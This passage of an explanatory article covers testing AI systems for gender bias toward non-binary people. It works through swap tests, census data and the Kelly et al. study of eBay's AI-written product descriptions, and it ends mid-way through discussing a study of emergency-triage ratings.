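# Binary gender categories in AI evaluation and product catalogues, and how to test for non-binary users

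## Gender labels, swap tests and non-binary people

A swap test, also called a counterfactual test, is a common way to check an AI system for gender bias. The tester changes only the part of an input that signals gender and compares the system's outputs for the two versions. Most swap tests use only two genders ("he" and "she", "men's" and "women's"), so they don't measure how the system treats non-binary people, whose gender isn't exclusively man or woman.

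On eBay, a seller can have a language model (an AI system that generates text) write an item's description from details such as its title, brand, colour and size. To test the model for gender bias, a tester can copy the listing for a women's t-shirt, change only "women's" to "men's", and have the model write several descriptions from each version, since it rarely writes the same description twice. The two listings form a counterfactual pair, and the word that differs is the gender cue. If the women's descriptions keep mentioning a flattering fit and the men's keep mentioning tough cotton, the cue made the difference, because nothing else in the input changed. Kelly, Tahaei and colleagues (2025) built 50 such pairs from eBay products for *Understanding Gender Bias in AI-Generated Product Descriptions*, which uses the t-shirt swap to explain the method. Such a pair doesn't show what the model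 would write for a shopper who is neither a man nor a woman.

### Sex, gender and transgender people

Statistics Canada's *Age, Sex at Birth and Gender Reference Guide* (2022) gives usable definitions of sex and gender, written for the national census. Sex at birth is the category, male or female, that others assign to a baby, usually based on the baby's reproductive system and other physical characteristics. Gender is a person's personal and social identity as a man, a woman or a non-binary person. It includes gender identity, which is the gender a person feels internally, and gender expression, which is how a person presents their gender through clothes, hairstyle, makeup or body language. Clothes can express a person's gender but don't determine it, so a man who wears a t-shirt from the women's department is still a man.

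"Non-binary" covers a range of identities. The Canadian census let people write in their own term, and about 70% of non-binary respondents wrote "non-binary". Others wrote "fluid", "agender" (having no gender) or "Two-Spirit", a term specific to some Indigenous peoples of North America.

A transgender person is someone whose gender differs from their sex at birth, and many transgender people are men or women. Test designers sometimes overlook this. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) worked with internet comments that carried separate labels for "male", "female" and "transgender", and warn against treating those labels as groups that don't overlap. A transgender woman, for example, belongs under both "female" and "transgender". So adding a "transgender" version to a men's and women's test does not make it a test for non-binary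 people.

Population figures vary with whether non-binary people are counted as transgender. Statistics Canada's *Canada is the first country to provide census data on transgender and non-binary people* (2022) counts the two groups separately. *How Many Adults and Youth Identify as Transgender in the United States?* (Herman and Flores, 2025) uses two government health surveys that first ask whether a person is transgender, so non-binary people who answer no aren't counted.

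| Who answered | Question | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canadians aged 15 and over, 2021 census | "What is this person's gender?" (male, female, or a blank to fill in) | 0.14% non-binary (41,355 people); 0.19% transgender men or women (59,460) | Statistics Canada |
| US adults, 2021–2023 | "Do you consider yourself to be transgender?" If yes: male-to-female, female-to-male or gender nonconforming | 0.8% transgender (2.1 million), a third of them gender nonconforming | Herman and Flores |
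| US high school students, 2023 | "Are you transgender?", after a one-sentence explanation | 3.3% of those aged 13 to 17 transgender; no follow-up on being non-binary | Herman and Flores |

Herman and Flores treat "gender nonconforming" as non-binary, partly because interviewers tell anyone who asks that the phrase means not identifying only as a man or only as a woman. Counted that way, roughly 0.27% of US adults are both transgender and non-binary, about twice the Canadian share for all non-binary people. Little can be concluded from this gap because the surveys asked different questions, and because one person can answer the Canadian census for a whole household, so a non-binary teenager whose parents don't know may well be recorded as a boy or a girl.

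Non-binary people skew young in both countries' figures. Non-binary Canadians aged 15 and over averaged 30 years of age, compared with 48 for everyone in that age range. The May 2026 census may produce better Canadian numbers. Statistics Canada replaced "male" and "female" with "man" and "woman" in the gender question and put it before the question on sex, according to the agency's *Content changes for the 2026 Census of Population* (2025). The prospects are worse in the United States, where federal agencies have removed more than 360 questions on sexual orientation and gender identity from their data collections since January 2025, according to the Williams Institute's *Impact Report 2026* (2026).

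### Three places where gender enters a system

In the t-shirt listing, "women's" is a product label that records how someone sorted the shirt. It fills the department field, which assigns each item in a catalogue to men, women, boys, girls or, on some sites, everyone. "Unisex" is also a product label, used for items sold to any gender. It does not mean "non-binary", and it gives no information about the wearer.

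Gender can also enter as an attribute of the user. On eBay, users include both the seller who uses the description tool and the buyer who reads the result. A shop might store a customer's gender in an account, the customer might mention it to a shopping assistant, or the model might guess it. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) studied such guesses by giving models text written to resemble a child's, asking about the writer, and coding each answer as girl, boy or non-binary. No real child was involved, so the result is about the models' assumptions.

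The output may also address or describe a person. A t-shirt's product description might address "you", describe the shirt as ideal for "any woman who likes to travel", or recommend it for "your daughter".

A garment's department, its seller's gender and its buyer's gender can all differ within one sale. Suppose a man sells a women's t-shirt that his sister no longer wears, and a non-binary shopper buys it because the cut suits them. A model wrote the description from the department alone, and it says that "she" will love the shirt. The department label may accurately record where the shop displayed the shirt, but the pronoun is still wrong for the buyer. If the description is meant for them, it misgenders them, meaning that it refers to them with gendered words that don't fit.

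A swap in one of these places doesn't test the others. Changing "women's" to "men's" in the listing shows how the model responds to the product's department. To learn how a shopping assistant treats a non-binary customer, a tester has to vary the customer information given to the assistant, and can leave the t-shirt in the women's department. A catalogue with two departments therefore limits swaps of the product label, but it isn't a reason to test only two kinds of user.

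### Counterfactual fairness and the text swap

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the idea behind the swap test for automated decisions such as lending and insurance pricing. Informally, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group.

To make "would have been" precise, they use a causal model, a set of equations for which facts about a person bring about which others. Call the protected attribute A (gender, say), the person's other observed features X, and the unobserved background factors U, which none of the observed facts cause. The system's output is Ŷ, and a subscript on Ŷ shows which value A takes while the background factors stay as they are. The system is counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x and attribute a,

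$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every possible output y and every value a′ that A could take. Both sides concern the same actual person. On the left, A keeps its real value. On the right, the analyst changes it to a′, in three steps:

1. Infer the person's background factors from what is known about them.
2. Set A to the new value.
3. Recompute everything that A influences, and then the output.

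The recomputing step does most of the work. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a car insurer uses car colour to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, and they have more accidents. People of a certain race also tend to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If the analyst changes a driver's race in the model, the colour of the car may change too, and the price with it, although the risk is the same. The pricing fails the test even though the insurer never looked at race. (In the simple linear case, the fix is to include race: a regression on colour and race together recovers the effect of aggressive driving.)

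The definition covers any value a′ of A, so it does not require two groups. Kusner and colleagues often code A as binary "for simplicity" and point out that this can be generalised.

The text swap keeps the comparison and drops the causal model. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, were studying software that scores comments for toxicity. A baseline model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Their criterion, counterfactual token fairness, is that for a text x and any version x′ with one identity word exchanged for another, the scores should differ by no more than a small tolerance:

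$$|f(x) - f(x')| \leq \epsilon$$

They acknowledge that this is much narrower. The swap changes words in a text, not people's identities, so it also avoids the objection that changing a person's race, and everything bound up in it, makes no sense even as a hypothetical. They also exclude some pairs from the requirement. For example, a good classifier should score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently because only the first is a common insult.

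The swap changes the gender word but leaves everything that gender affects unchanged. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) illustrates this with a loan applicant, who would probably have had a different income if their gender were different, because gender affects job opportunities. A text swap keeps the income the same. With the t-shirt, it keeps the brand, the size and the seller's description of the fit, though a shirt made for men might well have had a different cut.

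Swapping the department in a product listing also differs from Kusner and colleagues' definition, in which the protected attribute A belongs to a person, not a product. A model that passed the t-shirt test perfectly would respond evenly to two catalogue labels, but this would not show that it treats any particular shopper fairly.

### Why testers settled on two categories

If the formal definition allows any number of genders, the common restriction to two must come from somewhere else. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) reviewed 304 papers and found that most treated gender as binary. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviewed 106 papers on bias in multilingual and non-English models, published up to the end of 2024. In 72 of them, the words used to represent gender covered only male and female,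 while 18 included non-binary identities.

Swap tests tend to use two genders partly because of the material they are built from. Testers usually build counterfactual pairs from word lists or template sentences, and English supplies ready-made opposites such as he/she and man/woman. Other pronoun sets exist, but none is as obvious a third option. Even a two-way swap depends on the language. Gamboa and colleagues describe how "He was timid" and "She was timid" become the same sentence in Finnish, which has one pronoun for both, while in French a swap can change the endings of several other words. Researchers rewrote their sentences to get around both problems, so grammatical difficulties evidently don't have to rule out a test.

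Existing labels also lead researchers to use two categories. Kelly and colleagues used men's and women's versions because eBay sorts all clothing into those two departments, and they wanted inputs like the ones the model receives in real use. Habit is probably another reason. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models handle gender stereotypes and gender facts, justifies using two categories on the grounds that most related work does the same and that the models it tested rarely predict gender-neutral pronouns. The pronoun argument is a weak reason to leave non-binary people out of testing altogether, because non-binary users have reason to worry about a model that hardly ever produces singular "they".

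Sample size is a constraint when the data come from people. At the Canadian rate, a random sample of 10,000 people aged 15 and over would include about 14 who are non-binary, too few for most comparisons. Small numbers can also make individuals identifiable, so Statistics Canada sometimes publishes only two categories, "men+" and "women+", and distributes non-binary people between them. But a swap test on text needs no respondents, so a tester can write 500 listings with "men's" in them and another 500 with a different cue, however rare the corresponding customers are.

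With two groups, a tester can summarise the results as one difference or one ratio, and may be tempted to stop there even when the inputs cover more groups. For *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, Sabir and Sharma (2025) built a dataset of 2,511 sentence templates that use "them" as well as "him" and "her". But their headline results are ratios between men and women, and they acknowledge in their ethics statement that they treat gender as strictly binary. More groups require more pairwise comparisons, three for three groups and 45 for ten, but the arithmetic is manageable. In 2018, Garg and colleagues evaluated their toxicity models with 50 identity terms, swapping terms pair by pair and averaging the gaps in score.

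## What a men's and women's swap test found on eBay

Kelly and colleagues ran a swap test on 50 eBay listings. They also searched tens of thousands of descriptions posted by sellers and counted how many contained certain phrases. All of the study's findings about non-binary readers come from this count.

### From 10,000 descriptions to six types of bias

The researchers knew of no earlier work on bias in AI-written product descriptions, so they used real listings to build a list of problems to test for. They started with a random sample of 10,000 products that sellers had posted in September 2023, each with an English description by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that eBay was using. Clothing, shoes and accessories made up 22% of the sample.

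Twenty annotators reviewed the descriptions, one annotator to each, and answered questions about toxic language, stereotyping, exclusion and any other bias. They flagged 7,527 descriptions, far more than the researchers expected, partly because some annotators mistakenly treated any statement about who an item was for, such as "great for any baseball fan", as exclusionary.

That was too many for close reading, so the researchers gave the 7,527 to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with much the same questions and an instruction to answer yes in ambiguous cases. It kept 120. Four experts, who worked in diversity and inclusion or in testing AI systems for faults, then took 30 descriptions each and wrote open-ended comments. (All 24 annotators and experts described themselves as men or women.)

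GPT-4o probably rejected too many descriptions. One of the researchers read 200 that it had not flagged and found no bias, but that result is still compatible with a miss rate of about 1.5%, or about 110 of the 7,407 rejected descriptions. The study's later counts suggest that it missed more. Phrases such as "designed for women" appeared in 8.6% of GPT-3.5's descriptions of clothing, shoes and accessories. At that rate, the original 10,000 would contain about 190 descriptions with such phrases, more than GPT-4o kept for all types of bias combined. This hardly affects the list of bias types, because an expert can recognise a pattern from a few examples. But 120 in 10,000 can't be used as an estimate of how common bias was, and GPT-4o could have removed a rare type before any expert saw it.

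Most of the experts' comments concerned gender, so the researchers limited their list to gender and sorted the comments into six types.

| Type of bias | Example | How the researchers measured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body size assumptions | A size 4 dress is "a great fit for most" | Counting phrases |
| Target group exclusion | Pyjama pants are "designed exclusively for men" | Counting phrases and gendered words |
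| Target group assumptions | A baby bottle is "perfect for moms on-the-go" | Counting gendered words, then checking by hand |
| Bias in advertised features | Women's clothes "turn heads", men's jeans offer "comfort and durability" | Swap test |
| Product–activity associations | A women's coat suits "running errands" | Swap test |
| Persuasion disparities | "Order today" appears more often for men's products | Counting phrases |

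The two "target group" types differ in where the gender comes from. In target group exclusion, the listing usually already has a gender label, and the description states who the item is for in a way that leaves some people out. In target group assumptions, the listing gives no gender and the model adds one, for example by recommending a beer sign for a "man cave".

### How the swap test worked

A model may mention comfort more often in descriptions of men's clothes than women's because it is following a stereotype, or because the men's department contains more sportswear. Kelly and colleagues used the swap test to separate these explanations, since the garment stays the same in both versions. They ran it on GPT-3.5 and on an eBay model that the company had fine-tuned (trained further) on e-commerce data.

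1. They picked 50 products from the descriptions that the experts had highlighted, and swapped the department in each listing to make a pair.
2. They had each model write 500 descriptions for each pair of listings, presumably 250 from each version. That made 25,000 descriptions per model.
3. They masked the gendered words, so that "ideal for any active boy" would become "ideal for any active ____".
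4. They trained a classifier, a small program that learns to sort texts from labelled examples, to guess the department from the remaining words. It was a bigram classifier, meaning that it used pairs of neighbouring words.
5. They looked up which words and word pairs had helped it most.

Because the gendered words are masked, the classifier can succeed only if the rest of the description differs too. Without the masking, it could have relied on the word "boy" alone, and a high score would have shown only that the model had repeated the department.

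It guessed the right department more than 90% of the time for every set of descriptions, but to judge that figure, we also need the accuracy for edits unrelated to gender. The lists of words that gave away the department are more informative than the score. For one pair of children's jeans, "adventure", "toughest" and "lasting" pointed to the boys' version, while "dressy", "fashion", "silhouette" and "flattering" pointed to the girls' version. The researchers were particularly concerned about "silhouette", which draws attention to a child's body.

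The same pattern appeared in activities for a pair of sunglasses. "Outdoor activities", "beach" and "hiking" pointed to the men's version, while "running errands", "lounging" and "town" (as in a night on the town) pointed to the women's.

This is good evidence that the department label by itself changed what the two models wrote. We can't infer from it how often that happened across eBay, because the 50 products came from descriptions in which experts had already found something to highlight. A random 50 might well have shown weaker differences, particularly for products such as phone cases and board games, where a department rarely comes up.

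### Counting phrases in real listings

To count phrases, a tester lists them in advance, searches a large set of descriptions, and reports the share that contain at least one. The method does not require paired versions. Kelly and colleagues applied it to 50,000 randomly selected descriptions from each model, all from real listings. The GPT-3.5 descriptions dated from September 2023, and those from eBay's own model dated from July 2024.

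| What they counted | Where | GPT-3.5 | eBay's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls to action ("order now", "don't miss out") | Men's products | 27.0% | 24.2% |
| | Women's products | 21.5% | 21.3% |
| Phrases such as "designed for women" or "made for men" | Clothing, shoes and accessories | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Non-binary-exclusive phrases ("men and women") | Baby items | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| | Toys | 6.1% | 6.0% |
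| | Sporting goods | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Body size phrases ("all shapes", "fits most women") | Clothing | 10.1% | 14.3% |

Experts had remarked on how often calls to action such as "order today" appeared, but none had noticed a difference between men's and women's products. The researchers then checked whether the frequency varied. The gap was 5.5 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 2.9 for eBay's model, and chance is an unlikely explanation for either (p < 0.0001 and p = 0.024). A more serious concern is that the descriptions cover different items, so the gap might come from what each department sells. The swap test was designed to solve this problem, and counting the same phrases in the 25,000 swapped descriptions would have settled the question, but the researchers report no such count. They also didn't measure whether these phrases increase sales.

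The experts objected to the phrase "designed for women" on items that anyone could use, such as hats and pyjama pants. Another complaint was repetition. One description of a pair of track pants used the word "boy" four times in a paragraph, and across clothing, shoes and accessories the two models averaged 1.90 and 1.99 gendered words per description. The researchers grant that the model is, in a sense, only using the department it received. That defence has some merit when the label describes how a garment is cut, but much less when the item is a hat. "Made for men" also excludes women as much as non-binary people, so this count isn't specifically about non-binary readers.

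Non-binary-exclusive phrases, such as "for men and women", name only two genders, though they sound as if they include everyone. The researchers' list contains seven pairs of nouns, among them "boys and girls", "moms and dads" and "brothers and sisters". Each pair appears in both orders, with "and" and with "or", which makes 28 phrases. One description in the sample called a toy Porsche "perfect for boys and girls who love collecting toy cars".

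Baby items have the highest rate but the least evidence. They made up only 0.32% of the 10,000 descriptions in the first sample. If their share of GPT-3.5's 50,000 was similar, there were about 160 baby items, and the 10.6% rate is based on about 17 descriptions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 16%. The evidence for toys is much stronger. They made up almost 10% of the sample, which would mean about 4,900 listings, some 300 of them with a phrase from the list. Two different models, ten months apart, also gave nearly the same rates for toys.

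Any such list will miss some exclusionary descriptions. The instructions to the annotators gave a description of a Yahtzee set as fun for "mom, dad, and the kids" as an example of exclusion, but none of the 28 phrases matches it. The list also omits "his and hers" and "ladies and gentlemen". It could also flag harmless descriptions, since "male and female" might describe the two ends of a cable. For the body size list, the researchers read 50 flagged descriptions for each phrase and found no false alarms, but they describe no such check for the non-binary list. They also don't separate phrases that the model introduced from phrases that it copied, so some matches may come from sellers who put "for boys and girls" in the title.

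**Body size.** The counts showed assumptions about body size at similar rates for women's and men's clothing (10.7% and 9.4% with GPT-3.5, and 14.3% and 14.2% with eBay's model). The experts had associated these assumptions mainly with women's clothing. They may still have been partly right, because they had noticed that descriptions of women's clothes often mention the wearer's "curves", a word that isn't on the list.

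Target group assumptions were rare, with 43 cases in 50,000 descriptions from GPT-3.5 and 45 in 50,000 from eBay's model. The researchers found these cases by searching for gendered words in product categories where the model receives no gender or department, then removing false alarms such as film plots by hand. These descriptions presented dolls, jewellery and microwaves as products for women and girls, and tools, hip flasks and motorcycle-themed decorations as products for men.

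### Why the swap test could not detect exclusion of non-binary readers

A swap test measures the difference between the men's and women's versions, so it can't detect a phrase that excludes non-binary readers equally in both. For example, if a model ends 10% of its descriptions with "a great gift for men and women", regardless of department, the difference is zero and the model passes.

Kelly and colleagues' test masked gendered words, including "men" and "women", so the classifier would have received "a great gift for ____ and ____" anyway. Masking was the right choice for finding out whether girls' jeans get different adjectives from boys' jeans, but it removes the words needed to test for language that excludes non-binary people.

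The choice of products mattered as well. Every pair had a men's or boys' version and a women's or girls' version, but the researchers found phrases that exclude non-binary people in baby items, toys and sporting goods, many of which aren't for one gender. In their example, a model might describe sporting equipment labelled "unisex" as "suitable for men and women", which narrows any gender to two. A swap test can't cover such a listing because it has no men's or women's label to swap.

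Phrase counting avoids these problems because it compares each description with a fixed list, not with another description. It counts every listed phrase, even one that appears equally often everywhere. But somebody has to decide beforehand which phrases exclude people, and the count is only as good as that decision. The counts also don't show how either model would have written for a non-binary customer.

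Testers can combine counting with a swap that uses more than two versions. In *Towards Equitable AI*, Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025) had ChatGPT write slogans for a savings product aimed at "a male individual", "a female individual", "a non-binary individual" or "any individual", about 100 for each. They then counted words from four lists (empowerment, finance, product benefits and personalisation) and compared each group with the "any individual" slogans. One of the male slogans was "Savings made easy, man-style!" A non-binary one included "Embrace Your Unique Journey!", and "unique" is on the personalisation list. The paper appeared in February 2025, four months before the eBay study. Its prompts named the customer, so the test was not limited by a catalogue with only men's and women's departments.

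### What has changed since 2023

In 2025, Kelly and colleagues already described both models as ones eBay had previously used. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo models, and by November OpenAI no longer listed them among upcoming shutdowns. The percentages show that these kinds of wording reached real shoppers at noticeable rates in 2023 and 2024, but they aren't evidence of current rates at eBay or anywhere else.

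eBay's tool has changed too. The models in the study worked from a title, a category and details that the seller had supplied. According to eBay's *Ensuring Small Businesses Benefit from the AI Revolution*, its newer listing tool starts from the seller's photos and proposes the title, description and category itself. If so, the tool may also be choosing whether a t-shirt belongs in the men's or women's department, and nobody has published a test of how it chooses.

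Use of eBay's generative AI features has since grown. eBay says that more than 10 million sellers had used them by 2025 and had created over 300 million listings (Morton, *eBay Main Street Touts AI For Small Business*). Multiplying 300 million by the rates in the table would not give a useful estimate, because the models and the mix of products have both changed. Morton also notes that sellers have no field for adjusting the tone or emphasis of a generated description, so a seller who dislikes "perfect for moms and dads" has to edit it out by hand.

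There appears to be no later audit of AI-written product listings. The closest work, on persuasive messages, suggests that the stereotypes persisted in models after GPT-3.5. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with requests such as a message asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts, inserting "female" or "male" before "coworker". GPT-4o compared the two messages in each pair on 19 features of persuasive language. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed, in case it favoured whichever message came first. Across the models, messages to women tended to be warmer, more polite and more emotional, and messages to men more direct and more focused on arguments and results. Newer models weren't reliably better, and GPT-5 had a significantly larger gap than GPT-4.1.

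*Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) also provides some support for the gap in calls to action. Islam had GPT-4o and two other models write short messages about energy and climate for men and for women, then scored each message for verbs that convey agency, for certainty ("will", "must") as against hedging ("might", "could"), and for imperatives, the grammatical form of "order now". Messages aimed at men scored higher, and the gap widened when the prompts included a theme and a region. Because the prompts matched, differences between products can't explain this result as they might on eBay. But a message about fracking is very different from a listing for jeans, and both this study and the one by Pauli and colleagues compared only men and women.

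Not every model leans the same way. In 2024, Fulgu and Capraro gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o sentences in the style of a child, some stereotypically masculine and some feminine. The models attributed masculine sentences to girls far more often than feminine sentences to boys. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* repeated the test on ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. Two showed the same pattern, three showed the reverse, and five showed no significant difference. One of those five was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the result for GPT-3.5 did not hold for its successor. Getting a current figure for eBay means counting again in current listings, which is a fairly small job with the published phrase lists.

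## Whether the swap test matches real use

Kelly and colleagues used only eBay's two clothing departments because, they argue, a listing with any other label "would not capture how the model performs 'in the wild.'" This is an argument about ecological validity, which is how closely a test's inputs and results resemble those in real use.

The concern is reasonable. A language model will write a description for almost any input, including a t-shirt from the "Martian" department, and that description reveals little about a shop with no such department. Kelly and colleagues also present the two-gender design as a limitation, and call for later work to include more than two genders in both product descriptions and product categories. It is still unclear how many tests their reason rules out.

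### What the description tool received

eBay's tool gave the model an item's title, category and condition, plus any "aspects", which are details such as brand, colour and department. It gave the model nothing about the buyer.

In clothing listings, gender can appear in several of these fields at once. The annotators' instructions, which Kelly and colleagues reproduce, include a summer dress with "Women's" in the title, "Women" twice in the category path, and "Women" again as the department. To make a third version of that listing, a tester would have to change all three fields, but eBay offered no third option for the category or the department, so the "in the wild" argument is correct for this dress.

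It is weaker for other products. The same instructions include two listings for one model of bicycle. The black one had "Men" as its department, and its description called it "ideal for men who love to cycle". The pink one had no department, and its description recommended it to "any cycling enthusiast". The listings aren't a counterfactual pair, because the colour and frame size also differed, but they show that the AI model sometimes received a bicycle with a gender label and sometimes one without. A tester could therefore have compared men's, women's and blank versions of the same bicycle using only inputs that the tool already handled. "Unisex" would have been a realistic fourth version, since Kelly and colleagues mention sporting equipment with that label.

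A blank department would have made less difference for the dress, because the category path would still have placed it under "Women". Sellers write their own titles, so one could list a plain shirt in the men's department and call it "unisex" in the title. The model would then receive conflicting cues, which is a realistic input for clothing even in the two-department catalogue.

The men's and women's test also used listings that no seller had posted. A seller had listed the girls' jeans, and the researchers wrote the boys' version. Every swap test uses invented inputs like this, so a workable standard for "in the wild" is that a real seller could have submitted the input, even if none has. "Unisex" in a shirt's title meets that standard, but "non-binary" in the department field probably doesn't.

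### eBay's department values now

It is hard to establish whether eBay still has only two adult departments for clothing. eBay now calls aspects "item specifics" and sets the requirements category by category. Its *Item specifics requirements* page gives no department values but links to separate sheets for each area of the site, and those for fashion and clothing date from 2019 and 2021. The more recent *Size guidance* explains that accepted sizes depend on the category and the national site, but it doesn't list departments either. For clothing, the 2025 statement by Kelly and colleagues is still the best evidence.

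eBay's software interface for sellers has a request, getItemAspectsForCategory, that returns the current item specifics for one narrow category. eBay directs sellers to it for accepted sizes, and it should also show what the department field accepts, if the category has one. Because the answer may differ between dresses and hats, or between the British and American sites, a tester should run the request for every category in the test and save the results with the date.

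eBay's rules for sizes suggest that an invented department wouldn't get far. Sellers have to choose a size from the menu, and eBay warns those who use the software interface not to send made-up values, even where the technical documentation describes the field as free text. After an August 26 deadline, eBay may hide a clothing or footwear listing if it can't match the size to a supported one. If eBay treats departments the same way, then a listing with "non-binary" in that field is one that buyers would never see.

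The size rules also suggest a more realistic third version. When no menu option fits, eBay tells sellers to pick the closest one and explain the difference in the title, the description or an optional field. Its example is a garment labelled "One Size" that fits more like an extra small or small. By analogy, the seller of a shirt meant for anyone would choose "Men" or "Women" and add "unisex fit" to the title.

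None of this automatically applies to other catalogues. Google's *Gender [gender]*, a help page for shops that send product data to Google, describes a field that accepts "unisex" as well as "male" and "female", so a three-way test of that field would use only ordinary values. Even at eBay, the argument concerns a tool that started from the seller's own details, whereas the newer tool described earlier starts from photos and proposes the category itself. A realistic test of that newer tool might start with photos of the same shirt on different people and treat the department as one of the outputs.

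### Shoppers who don't match the department

The department in a listing doesn't determine who reads the description. In *Why the men's section on eBay is an untapped goldmine*, an article sponsored by eBay, Ferris describes shopping in the women's section for skirts and dresses and in the men's section for most other clothes. Ferris, who has broad shoulders and long limbs, buys jackets and other top layers from the men's section for the fit, and treats the labels as a guide to the shapes and materials on offer. One writer's account in a promotional piece can't show how common this habit is. But eBay paid for an article encouraging it, so the company evidently expects some customers to shop this way.

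Describing a men's jacket as "made for men" is wrong for a buyer who is a woman or non-binary. The catalogue limits only the labels that go into the model, so a tester can catch that phrase without inventing a new department, by entering an ordinary men's jacket and judging the output with those buyers in mind.

The departments themselves can also cause harm. The charity Shelter sells second-hand clothes online, and its *Gender Neutral Clothing* introduces a range that isn't sorted by gender because, it says, not everyone feels comfortable shopping in a men's or women's section. A test that takes the departments as given can't detect this discomfort. Even if the model wrote identical descriptions for both departments, a non-binary shopper would still have to pick one.

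Sometimes a shop treats the choice of department as information about the shopper. According to ChannelX's *New eBay Explore AI shopping discovery experience* (2024), eBay launched a personalised feed that was limited at first to men's or women's fashion. Shoppers could then choose among the same six styles on either side (classic, casual, activewear, streetwear, maximalist and vintage), so the split had little to do with style. It may still have been useful for sizes and fit, but a tester who studied only the recommendations within each side would have missed the choice between men's and women's fashion.

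### Why a "non-binary department" is the wrong third version

A test that compares "men's" and "women's" departments doesn't need "non-binary" to be complete, because departments sort garments, largely by cut and sizing and by where shoppers expect to find them. There is no non-binary cut, and non-binary shoppers already buy from the existing departments. Adding "non-binary" would be sensible in a question about people.

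A model given a "non-binary t-shirt" would have few real listings to imitate. It might write about pride or self-expression, much as ChatGPT wrote about a "unique journey" in the savings slogans described earlier. That result would be evidence of what the model associates with the word "non-binary", which can be worth knowing. But non-binary shoppers on eBay read descriptions of men's and women's t-shirts, so thetest wouldn't measure what they see.

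A "unisex" label makes a more useful third version, because it tests whether the model narrows "everyone" to "men and women". The useful versions of the t-shirt test therefore depend on what the tester wants to find out:

| What the tester changes | What the tester can learn | Would it happen in real use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Department, from women's to men's | Whether the department changes the description | Yes |
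| Department, left blank | Whether the model adds a gender of its own | Yes for many products; in clothing, the category may still give a gender |
| Title, with "unisex" added | Whether the model narrows "everyone" to two genders | Yes |
| Department, changed to "non-binary" | What the model associates with the word | Probably not on eBay |
| A shopper's stated gender, with the t-shirt unchanged | Whether an assistant treats a non-binary customer differently | Yes for a shopping assistant; no for the description tool |

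The shopper row became relevant to eBay in May 2025, when the company launched an AI agent that gives shoppers personalised guidance in conversation (Marioni, 2025, *eBay unveils AI agent aimed at helping shoppers unearth hidden ‘treasures’*). A customer can tell such an agent anything, including "I'm non-binary and I need a shirt for a wedding".

### OpenAI's test of how ChatGPT treats its users

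The best-known test of this kind comes from OpenAI. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues describe it in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. "First-person" fairness is fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Most earlier fairness work concerned people whom a system helps someone else judge, such as job applicants.

ChatGPT may know a user's name because the user typed it into the settings or because the memory feature saved it from an earlier chat. The researchers replayed real prompts, changing only the user's name. In one of their examples, a user asks for simple projects for "ECE". The chatbot interpreted this as early childhood education when the user had a woman's name, and as electrical and computer engineering when the user had a man's name.

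Most differences between two responses are harmless, since a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice. The researchers therefore had a second language model compare the responses and judge whether any difference reflected a harmful stereotype. This also meant that people didn't have to read private chats. The researchers averaged the judgements over many prompts to get a harmful-stereotype score. OpenAI reported that fewer than 1% of the differences caused by names reflected a harmful stereotype, and that open-ended tasks such as writing a story produced the most.

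The inputs are about as realistic as they can be in a swap test, since users wrote the prompts and the name goes where ChatGPT would normally find one. But ChatGPT doesn't know the user's name in every chat, so the score has to be scaled down to estimate the rate across all chats. Suppose ChatGPT knew the name in 15% of chats, and the name led to a harmful stereotype in 1 of every 1,000 of those. Names would then lead to a harmful stereotype in about 1 of every 6,700 chats overall. That figure would still miss users who reveal their gender another way, such as by mentioning "my husband" or asking about a pregnancy.

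The design of the eBay test follows from the departments in eBay's catalogue. ChatGPT has no departments, and its users can describe themselves however they like, but the ChatGPT study compared only two genders because it used names to indicate gender.

### What a name can signal

A first name is evidence of gender because parents tend to choose different names for girls and boys. Testers can therefore list names that mostly belong to women and names that mostly belong to men, but they can't list names for non-binary people in the same way. Some non-binary people choose a new name and others keep the one their parents gave them, and names such as Robin and Alex also belong to plenty of men and women. The name "Robin" gives a model less information about gender than "Jessica" does, and no particular reason to infer that the person is non-binary.

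Adding a third group of names to a chatbot test would therefore measure how the model handles uncertainty about gender. A test of how it treats non-binary users has to state the user's identity or pronouns in the input. Such a test can still be realistic, because a user might naturally write "I'm non-binary, please use they/them" on the settings page where they can enter a name.

Names also suggest race, age and class. A tester who replaces "Keisha" with "Connor" has probably changed the model's guess about race as well as gender. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested whether language models rate emergency patients differently when the patient's gender changes. To avoid changing race too, Young and Matthews chose each replacement from names common among people of the same race. They also measured the effects of the name and the gender word separately.

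Young and Matthews used short patient summaries that listed name, age, gender, main complaint, vital signs, history and medications in a fixed format. They took the details from real records of a Boston hospital's emergency department between 2011 and 2019, but invented the names because the hospital data contains none. Each of five models rated the patient's urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). In the main test, the second version of each summary changed both the name and the gender word.

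DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating in 12.0% of pairs. When it did, the female version came off worse about 2.15 times as often as the male one. For Gemini-3-Flash, the corresponding figures were 11.7% and 1.34. (The percentages include random variation between runs, so the direction of the changes is more informative here.)

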